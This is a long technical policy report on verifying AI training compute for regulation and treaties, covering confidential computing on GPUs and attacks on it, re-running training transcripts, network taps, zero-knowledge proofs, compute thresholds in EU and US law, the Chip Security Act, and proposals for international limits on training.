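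Baker and colleagues note that Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore have also built or announced versions of confidential computing for AI chips. A treaty would probably have to cover several makers' products, and each would need its own reference values and security review.

Ansari's broader conclusion still holds, because a protected group of eight or 72 chips is far smaller than a frontier cluster. The 20,000 H100s in the running example would form 2,500 groups of eight. The same number of Rubin GPUs, at 72 per rack, would fill 278 racks. To certify a run across a whole cluster, the verifier would have to attest every group, confirm that the groups communicated only with each other and combine their records. Nvidia's documents describe protection within a server or rack but don't describe a certificate for a whole training run.

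For its confidential containers, a way of packaging protected software, Nvidia requires all the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. This may help the verifier, because an operator using that system cannot set aside a few unprotected GPUs in the same server.

### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by the company Confidential.ai, compared the same server of eight B200s with and without protection. With well-configured software, protection slowed inference by about 1–3%. Without the right adjustments, the slowdown could be 30–40%, because the GPU kept waiting for encrypted transfers to finish. Nvidia's own tests on the newer B300 found that protection reduced inference throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many the server handled at once.

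Training suffers more because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links:

| Training on eight B200s | Added time with protection |
|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Roughly 43-billion-parameter model that uses only part of itself for each token | 11% |
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 8-bit | 24% |

The arithmetic itself was hardly any slower. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 146-day run to 165 days, a substantial delay for a developer in a close race. A 24% slowdown would stretch it to 181 days.

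Confidential mode could slow a run on thousands of chips more. On the tested system, it prevented GPUs from sending data directly to the network that connects servers, so data had to pass through the main processors at both ends. The benchmark did not measure how much this slowed the work. A new standard for adding devices to a protected environment should eventually allow direct transfers, but the tested hardware and drivers did not support it.

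Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling and some fine-grained timers, because their readings could leak protected information. This could be a problem for a verifier that wants both a confidential run and detailed readings to classify the workload. The secure firmware would probably have to collect the readings itself and release only a summary.

A developer that trains on its own machines may be able to avoid some of these drawbacks, because it doesn't need to hide its data from the machines' operator. The verifier mainly needs integrity, meaning assurance that nobody altered the code, data or records. VerifiableFL provides integrity without secrecy by using protected environments called exclaves, whose contents the operator can read but not change. This would be unsuitable for rented machines, where the developer has to protect its model from the cloud company.

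### Attacks on protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly defeated commercial TEEs. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, and others use side channels, indirect signs such as timing or power use that reveal something about the data inside. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

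In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on current server processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described it as low-cost and said it defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could extract signing keys from the Intel and AMD systems and use them to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. AI work could then run outside the TEE while appearing to run inside it, so a prover could obtain a valid certificate for a run that the hardware never protected.

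The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel and AMD do not guarantee protection against physical interference with the connection between processor and memory. It adds that AMD planned no firmware updates in response to the attack and that Intel cannot fix its memory encryption with an update. The researchers had also forged an Intel attestation report that passed at the highest level of trust, though its measurements were meaningless.

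The protocols around the hardware can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on encrypted connections that include an attestation. The attestation identified the software but not the machine running it, so a user could check one machine and be connected to another. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. For compute verification, each certificate should therefore identify a particular chip, and the verifier should check that chip against its inventory.

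Exclaves would reduce the damage from side channels because they contain no keys that could leak and be used for forgery. The only secret is a signing key held in a separate security processor. The researchers could not change AMD's firmware, so the current version only imitates this arrangement. They also assume that nobody will physically extract the key from the security processor.

### Who controls the machines

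The value of a certificate depends heavily on who has physical access to the hardware. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company normally can't open the servers, so it would need the company's help to carry out a physical attack, and the company would risk its business by helping. A regulator that trusts the cloud company could therefore reasonably rely on attested code and settings, at least for work within one server or rack.

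A developer with its own data centre has the access it needs to forge certificates, but the threat of inspections, fines and whistleblowers may still deter it. Forging them for a large run would also take deliberate work by people who could later testify.

A state that owns the machines is in a much stronger position because it can practise attacks on spare chips, employ specialists and prevent its staff from talking to inspectors. The makers do not guarantee protection against physical attacks, which is the guarantee the verifier most needs in this case.

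Baker and colleagues consider these problems severe but not necessarily permanent. They suggest surrounding the servers with tamper-evident cameras, opening the hardware designs to outside experts and giving AI chips a separate area used only for security, which leading chips lack. But chipmakers have little commercial reason to accept slower products or later releases, and many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, so a single flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

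Seals and cameras could make today's TEEs more useful, because an attacker would have to get past them to reach the hardware. A verifier could also revoke a stolen key, but only after discovering the theft. Until rival states have tested such protections together, neither should accept a certificate from the other's machines as sufficient evidence. The prover can still use the certificate to specify exactly which code, settings and data it claims to have used, and the verifier can test that claim by repeating part of the computation on chips it trusts.

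## Re-running or mathematically proving parts of a training run

If a second set of chips repeats a training run with the same starting weights, data and settings, it should produce almost the same model. A verifier that does not trust the prover's chips, or the certificates they sign, can therefore test a declared run by repeating parts of it on other chips. But those chips need the prover's code, data and weights, which the prover most wants to protect.

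### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a training transcript for each run. It has three parts:

- the settings, including the random seed, a number that determines every random choice in the run
- the training data, in the order in which the model processed them
- checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at regular intervals.

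A check could work as follows:

1. Before training, the prover gives the verifier a commitment to the settings and the order of the data.
2. During the run, the prover saves checkpoints.
3. The prover reports hashes of the whole transcript. Only then does the verifier pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. The prover takes the files for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there confirms that the files match the hashes.
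5. The cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the later checkpoint.
6. If they match, programs on the same cluster check whether the run followed the rules, for example by searching the data or testing the finished model. Only the agreed answers leave the cluster.

The verifier should pick segments only after the prover has recorded the run, because a prover that knew the choice in advance could record those segments honestly and invent the rest.

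#### How many segments to repeat

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats a sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a genuine segment, so the chance that all k checks do is (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one.

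*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) points out that the number of checks does not grow with the amount of computation. It depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to find. To detect a false share of 0.1% with the same confidence, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

The model in the earlier example had 500 billion parameters and trained for 2 million steps, using 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run has 20,000 segments, so 300 checks that each re-run one segment repeat 1.5% of it. A trusted cluster of 300 similar chips could do this in about the time the original run took on 20,000 chips. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the same 300 checks would repeat only 0.15% of the run, but at 1,000 gigabytes per checkpoint, the prover would have to keep 200 million gigabytes instead of 20 million, plus the running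 averages that the training software needs to resume.

Sampling detects large falsehoods well. To misreport 10^25 FLOP of this run, the prover would have to falsify about a tenth of the segments, and 30 checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing that. But if the prover used forbidden data in a single segment, 300 checks would have a 1.5% chance of selecting it. The method therefore suits rules about amounts of computation better than rules about small quantities of dangerous data.

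The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs. If it recognised only half of them, the 95% in the first example would fall to 78%.

#### Proof-of-learning and forged transcripts

Shavit's proposal builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who trained a model. Only the real trainer should have the intermediate checkpoints. The verifier repeats selected segments of the training run and accepts the transcript if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Other researchers later produced forged transcripts that passed this test.

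Verifying that a training run followed a rule is harder than settling who owns a model. A thief claiming a model has only the finished weights and perhaps the data, but a prover that has broken a rule can start from the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost on a convincing fake. Shavit found no protocol that is provably secure against such a prover and left this as an open problem.

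Some precautions make forgery harder. The verifier can require the starting weights to come from a short random seed, so that the prover cannot present a partly trained model as a fresh start. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test based on memorization. A model temporarily performs a little better on examples it has just trained on, so a checkpoint can indicate whether it was trained on the declared data. In their experiments, the complete procedure caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, but this does not rule out unpublished attacks.

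Reinforcement learning fits this scheme poorly, because the prover cannot commit beforehand to rollouts that the model has yet to generate.

### Why repeated runs differ

A floating-point number keeps a limited number of digits, so a chip rounds after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Different types of chip split a large calculation among different numbers of circuits and add the pieces in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow as training continues.

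*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) compares training on three types of Nvidia GPU. With the same software, random seed and data, an image-recognition model was 89.9% accurate when trained on one type and 90.7% on another. A verifier that allows for such differences may also accept forged results that fall within the same margin.

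One remedy is to repeat the run on the same type of chip, with software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on eight H100s took 1.6% longer with short text sequences and 8.2% longer with the longest tested. But one common way of splitting a model among the chips in a server has no efficient deterministic version yet. The settings that made this method repeatable reduced the speed of data exchange between chips by 64% to 89%, although some of that delay may overlap with other work.

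#### Matching results across different chips

Two rival states may not want to rely on the same type of chip. The method of Srivastava and colleagues lets an auditor reproduce a run exactly on a different type:

1. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most discrepancies, because they affect only the last digits.
2. Sometimes a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the direction in which it rounded such values.
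3. The auditor repeats the training and copies the logged direction whenever its own chip would have rounded the other way.
4. Both sides hash their weights at intervals and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, which summarises many hashes in one. If the two summaries differ, a search that halves the range each time finds the first interval where the runs diverged.

The researchers obtained identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, using an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For the language model, the log took about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

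These overheads would probably be higher for a frontier model. The method needs higher-precision arithmetic than the model uses, whereas developers have moved to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic to save time. The tests did not include training spread over many chips. The log also grows with the amount of data in each step. The language model in the tests processed 512 tokens per step, while the running example processes 16 million. If the log grew in proportion, it would exceed 600 gigabytes per step even for the small model.

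Cankaya instead records everything that determines the order of the additions, then imitates the original chip in software. The record includes the type of chip, the software versions, how the model was divided and the number of requests handled together. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model, but the emulator is not yet optimised for speed.

#### Honest errors

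Exact repetition creates a new problem because chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The running example used about 70 million chip-hours, so it would contain 700 to 7,000 errors. If each one altered the weights, 3% to 30% of the 20,000 segments would fail an exact check, and a sample of 300 would include roughly 10 to 90 failures caused by chip errors rather than cheating.

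Random faults can also cause mismatches, so a verifier could not treat every mismatch as cheating, and a prover could pass off deliberate changes as faults. Cankaya recommends that both sides test the system to learn what typical false alarms look like, and agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches. No test yet reliably separates random faults from deliberate changes.

### Runs that have no transcript

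A genuine transcript shows that a declared run took place, but it doesn't rule out other, undeclared runs. Shavit suggested that firmware on every chip hash the weights held in memory at random moments, on average once every ten days, and save the hash. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random selection of chips and demand a transcript that accounts for each one.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

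However, the logging firmware would run on the prover's own chips, so the scheme depends on inspectors noticing any tampering. To avoid this dependence, a verifier has to collect evidence outside the chip.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary equipment in some industries, and the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 of them to record trading traffic. To verify AI work, a tap would also hash the traffic.

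Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has designed a complete system around taps. It assumes two rival states with excellent hackers, neither of which will trust a complex chip from the other. Each side relies on electronics it made itself, and both inspect the few simple optical parts they share. The system would work like this:

1. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the traffic between a group of servers and the outside.
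2. The tap hashes the copy in small blocks without interpreting it.
3. The hashes leave on a fibre that both sides can read. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sends nothing else.
4. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest that links the hashes to particular jobs.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover feeds the traffic behind them into a sealed auditing environment on its own site.
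6. The environment holds at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each confirms the hashes, repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the rules.
7. A result leaves the environment only if the clusters agree.

Each cluster would combine ordinary AI chips with a small, simple controller. The controller would give the chips the inputs but not the result the prover declared, so a compromised chip could not return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

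The prover also has to guard against hidden signals in the timing or brightness of the light leaving a tap. In Cankaya's design, the prover receives the signal and resends it with its own transmitter, which removes such variations. The verifier checks a copy of the resent signal to confirm that the prover did not alter it. A malicious device could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the two sides would need a limit on faults.

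#### What taps would miss

The system exists only as a working draft, and Cankaya works it out for inference. A few hundred chips that serve customers exchange little data with the outside, which makes them easy to monitor, whereas chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts with each other. The verifier could place taps only at the edge of the training cluster, or it could develop much faster taps for the links inside, though these taps would probably have to record random samples. Taps at the edge record what enters and leaves the cluster, but the verifier has to re-run computation to establish what happened in between.

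A prover might also try to send data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 250 years. That limit would stop a prover from exporting a secretly trained frontier model, but not from sending out short answers produced by the model.

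Re-runs must also match the original computation exactly for taps to work well. If the verifier accepts small differences as rounding noise, a prover can hide data in them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about the last digits of a cluster's output.

Nobody has measured the cost of the whole system. Cankaya aims to keep it below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

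### A mutually verified data centre

Harack and colleagues propose carrying out the checks in a neutral data centre. The states involved would build, inspect and guard it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with any of them. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' agreement. The commitments could come from taps in the prover's data centre or from confidential computing on its chips, and using both would provide two independent sources.

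The data could travel under two layers of encryption, one with the prover's key and one with the verifier's, so that neither side could read the files until they reached the neutral centre. The verifier could also withhold its key until a model had passed the checks. The prover could not use the model before then, which would give it a strong reason to resolve doubts quickly.

If automated checks gave an unclear answer, a human assessor could look at selected material inside the centre and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards like a computer's, Harack and colleagues discuss restricting the assessor's later work and, in extreme cases, requiring years of living in isolation. They consider such isolation unworkable in most situations.

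Cankaya's draft puts the auditing environment inside the prover's facility so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. A state would probably find this more acceptable for its most sensitive models. But every site would need its own environment, and each one is another place where secrets could leak to the verifier. With a neutral centre, only one building would need protecting, but the data would have to be moved there. In the running example, that means moving at least 300,000 gigabytes of checkpoints for 300 segments, which could be done on encrypted disks. The host country could also seize the building if the agreement collapsed.

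Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre computation within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that the necessary devices outside the chips might take as little as several months. The shorter estimate seems optimistic for the whole system because, as they note, no civilian AI data centre is thought to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and reaching that standard will take years.

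### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of two balls is red and the other green. The balls feel the same. The verifier hides them, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours can always tell. A bluffer has to guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After enough correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned which ball is red.

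To prove a computation, software turns each step into equations, called constraints. The prover shows that it has intermediate values that satisfy all of them, without revealing the values. For AI, the statement being proved might be that a committed set of weights and data produced a committed result. The verifier receives a short proof that it can check quickly, and neither side needs a trusted cluster.

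#### Measured costs

Producing the proof takes the most computation. The table gives results from earlier systems, as reported by Cankaya, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and by Srivastava and colleagues.

| What the proof covered | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One use of a small language model | 81 million | About 1 hour on 128 processor cores |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
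| One step of a limited form of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds on an A100 |
| One full training step on 16 images | 10 million | 22 minutes |

At 40% utilisation, an A100 would need less than half a second for the pass over 2,048 tokens, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long as the work. Proving a whole training run would multiply the computation by about 500,000, according to an estimate by Baker and colleagues that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale.

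Proving only a sample of passes makes the computation more manageable. Cankaya calculates that one A100 could prove about 108 of the 13-billion-parameter passes a day, so three could make the 300 checks in the earlier example. A company with 200,000 GPUs could dedicate 100 of them to proofs and produce about 11,000 a day. If none failed, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

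Those figures are for inference on 2,048 tokens. A training step in the running example processes 16 million tokens and includes the backward pass. Earlier systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because the proofs use whole numbers while AI chips use floating-point numbers. The difference rarely matters for a single answer from a finished model, but it accumulates over millions of training steps.

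#### A blueprint for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that is meant to overcome both problems. It avoids proving the whole run:

1. Before training, the prover commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. Network taps, or network cards with signed firmware, separately hash the traffic between servers.
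3. The auditor picks steps or single operations at random.
4. The prover repeats the chosen part on its own GPUs to recover the intermediate values.
5. A zero-knowledge proof shows that these values match the earlier hashes and that a random selection of them follows from the declared calculation, including its floating-point rounding.

The last step uses the sampling formula again. For each matrix multiplication it checks, the proof recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10^-20. The auditor learns the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not the rest of its design.

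The paper projects that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. If the overhead took the form of delay, a 146-day run would take 3 to 15 days longer. Deterministic training is the largest component and the only one that has been fully measured, though on a model less than a fiftieth of the size. The hashing is expected to add 0.5% to 1.5%.

The cost of the proofs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The paper's standard plan includes ten such proofs and thousands of much smaller ones for $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget. If 1% of steps were false, proving ten complete steps would catch a false one only about 10% of the time, so the plan relies heavily on the smaller proofs, most of which test a single operation. Proving 500 to 1,000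 randomly chosen complete steps would cost $7 million to $14 million, which could raise the total overhead to 10% of the budget or more.

Compliance with a compute threshold is much cheaper to verify, at an estimated $15,000 to $25,000. A few checks should expose a substantial understatement of compute, because a larger model would not match the committed weights and extra training steps would appear in the taps' count of exchanges between servers.

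The design still requires trusting hardware. Without an independent record from the taps, a prover could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened. The network cards are easier to install than taps, but using them means relying on signed firmware again.

#### Whether 36 months is realistic

The authors expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They compare this with six to ten years for custom verification chips. The timetable depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems, three of which they consider critical:

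- a deterministic version of the most expensive part of training that adds less than 5% to its running time
- a fixed way to match the traffic on the cables with the values inside the model
- a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a language model in the chips' own arithmetic, for at least a million parameters.

Nobody has produced such a proof, and according to the paper, the protocol would have to be redesigned if a fundamental obstacle prevents one. The target is a model with a million parameters, which is tiny compared with a frontier model.

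The blueprint also covers only the initial training of dense models. It does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, runs spread over several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include several leading open models. The 36-month target is therefore plausible for a demonstration on one kind of training, but probably too short for a system that could police frontier development in general.

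### Choosing between the methods

| | Repeating transcripts | Network taps and sealed checking | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The shared cluster, and the tests for forged transcripts | Their own devices, simple optical parts and physical guards | The cryptography and the checking program; for training, also the taps or network cards |
| What the verifier learns | Hashes and agreed answers | Hashes and agreed answers | Hashes, proofs and the model's approximate size |
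| Where the secrets go | Into the shared cluster | Into the auditing environment, on or off the prover's site | Nowhere outside the prover's control |
| Cost | The share of the run repeated, plus storage; 1.6–8.2% more time for determinism in one test | Not measured; the target is below 10% of the hardware's price | About 2–10% projected for training, plus the proofs |
| Readiness | Works on small models; no protocol is secure against all forgeries | Parts are on sale; nobody has built the whole system | Measured only for single passes and steps; demonstration projected for 2029 |

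Repeating segments is the most practical choice for now, because it needs no new cryptography and a smaller sample takes less compute. Its main weakness is that the evidence comes from the prover. Taps would correct this by establishing part of the record independently, so the two methods should be used together. Zero-knowledge proofs could later replace the shared cluster, which Cankaya treats as a fallback until the proofs mature.

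All three methods depend on training that gives the same result when repeated, so deterministic training is the most useful investment whichever method is adopted. Developers could also start keeping training transcripts and publishing their hashes now, as Shavit recommends. This would show how much the records cost to keep and how often an accurately recorded run fails verification, though it would not prove that there were no other runs.

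## Which rules attested measurements can support

The main compute thresholds in European and American law depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. Attested meters could check many of these figures, because the laws require little more than a total for each model. Proposed treaties to limit AI training are much harder to verify, because they require evidence that nobody ran a forbidden job, even when the inspected party is a government.

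### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Developers estimate the compute themselves, using either of the Commission's two methods, and nobody outside the company has to measure it.

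A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it in about six months, so independently checking whether a model had reached it would mean metering very small clusters.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company often cannot know the original figure, so the guidelines supply fallback values. If developers published an attested total with each model, modifiers could use that instead, but some developers would not want to disclose it.

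US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and large computing clusters. The cluster rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate reach that computing threshold. A verifier could have checked the cluster rule from a list of chips and their connections, without a meter. The order required no independent measurement for either rule.

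California and New York then adopted the 10^26 figure in laws enacted in late 2025, and Illinois did the same in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) compares the three laws, which all require transparency reports and the reporting of safety incidents, with heavier duties for the largest companies. They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect includes every major developer in the world. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

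None of the duties Crowell & Moring lists includes an independent measurement of training compute. Illinois comes closest, because it will require annual outside audits of large developers from January 2028, but those audits concern the models' risks and efforts to reduce them. An auditor could still ask how a developer knows which of its models exceed 10^26 FLOP, and a signed operation count would be a good way for the developer to answer.

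Federal policy has moved away from fixed thresholds. A recent executive order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Compute meters would help only if the director chose a definition based on compute.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill most likely to put new security requirements on AI chips concerns where the chips are, not what they compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

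A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Exporters would also have to report failed checks and signs of tampering. More advanced mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment.

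Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Tavenner works, compared five ways of locating chips and judged that only physical inspections and "pings" were currently good enough. In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

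The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects were good. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported a group of chip bills. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act, though the Act's final wording may differ from the March version.

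Knowing where a chip is does not establish whether it is training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. The Act would still help with compute accounting, because reports from chips have to be reconciled against an inventory. Rehman notes that the March text allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. That record would not include chips that stay in the United States.

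### Vendor tools and pilots

Chipmakers already sell or give away tools for monitoring large numbers of chips. Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service tracks the power use, temperature, utilisation and faults of a customer's data-centre GPUs. It also checks daily that every GPU is genuine and has approved firmware and settings.

The chip signs only the second group of readings. The usage figures come from a program on the host computer, which the chip's owner controls, so a regulator could not rely on them. The service also supports attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100. Even so, it shows that a chipmaker can routinely collect signed evidence from large fleets. To turn the service into a compute meter, Nvidia would have to add a protected operation count to the signed evidence.

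Pilots of more ambitious methods have begun, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that uses network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200s to repeat declared computations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification devices for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures, which should make the results more credible than a company's own tests.

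Neither pilot is a working service that reports attested compute use. Amodo's examples of claims to verify are mostly about the kind of work being done, such as that chips are running only inference, that a model in use passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. These claims would be more useful than compute totals in an agreement between rival developers, but verifying them requires the less mature methods.

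### Agreements that would limit training

In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies called for US support of an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Proposals for formal limits are older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a draft treaty that borrowed principles from those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

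*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed plans. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

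These limits are very low by current standards. The ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Under the plan, governments would first have to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, even if they are a small share of the world's supply. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference at each monitored site. For permitted medium-sized runs, they would also need evidence about code to check that the developer used only approved methods. The plan would restrict some AI research too, but measurements can't detect ideas, so enforcement there relies on interviews, whistleblowers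 and intelligence.

The 16-chip limit is better at preventing violations of the ban than of the approval rule. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to perform 10^22. A small unmonitored group could therefore complete a run that required approval, and inspectors would need some other way to detect it.

MIRI has also considered agreements under which countries test each other's models. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work points out that the verifier must know the model under test is the one in use, since a country could submit a weaker model instead. An attested fingerprint of the weights would address this if the chips were secure enough.

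Scher and colleagues do not expect on-chip devices to be ready at the start. Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips, and better devices could later reduce the number of inspections. Notes on a related draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, are stricter. They would require permanent on-site monitoring or switching the chips off until remote monitoring is secure. The notes would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, but concede that other countries might find this unfair.

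Both plans focus on training because inference is harder to police. According to the notes, as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing AI research on their own. That assumption looks much weaker now, and the July 2026 statement was specifically about *automated* AI development. If a finished model can do dangerous research, a verifier needs to know what people are asking it to do, which an operation count cannot show. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive.

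### Commercial, non-state and state adversaries

How secure a meter must be depends on who might want to defeat it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary.

Commercial companies might try to avoid fees or reporting duties, mostly by looking for weaknesses in software or disguising their work as something else. Signed firmware and similar protections can deal with much of this, and leading chips already have them in some form.

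Well-resourced non-state groups, especially in countries with lax enforcement, could also attack the hardware, though only selectively. The protection has to make an attack more expensive than compliance, which is the same standard Ansari applies to companies.

States have specialised laboratories that could defeat the protection on an individual chip, but repeating this on thousands of chips would be very hard. Ansari therefore considers tamper evidence sufficient here, except against changes made before the chips leave the factory.

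Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Domestic regulators can rely on cloud billing records, identity checks on customers and legal duties to report, which are all available now or nearly so. A treaty would depend on on-chip metering, proofs of how a model was trained, secure processors attached to chips and hardware off-switches, none of which has progressed beyond research. But Ansari's core list for treaties also includes physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment, which governments can already use. This supports MIRI's plan to begin with inspectors.

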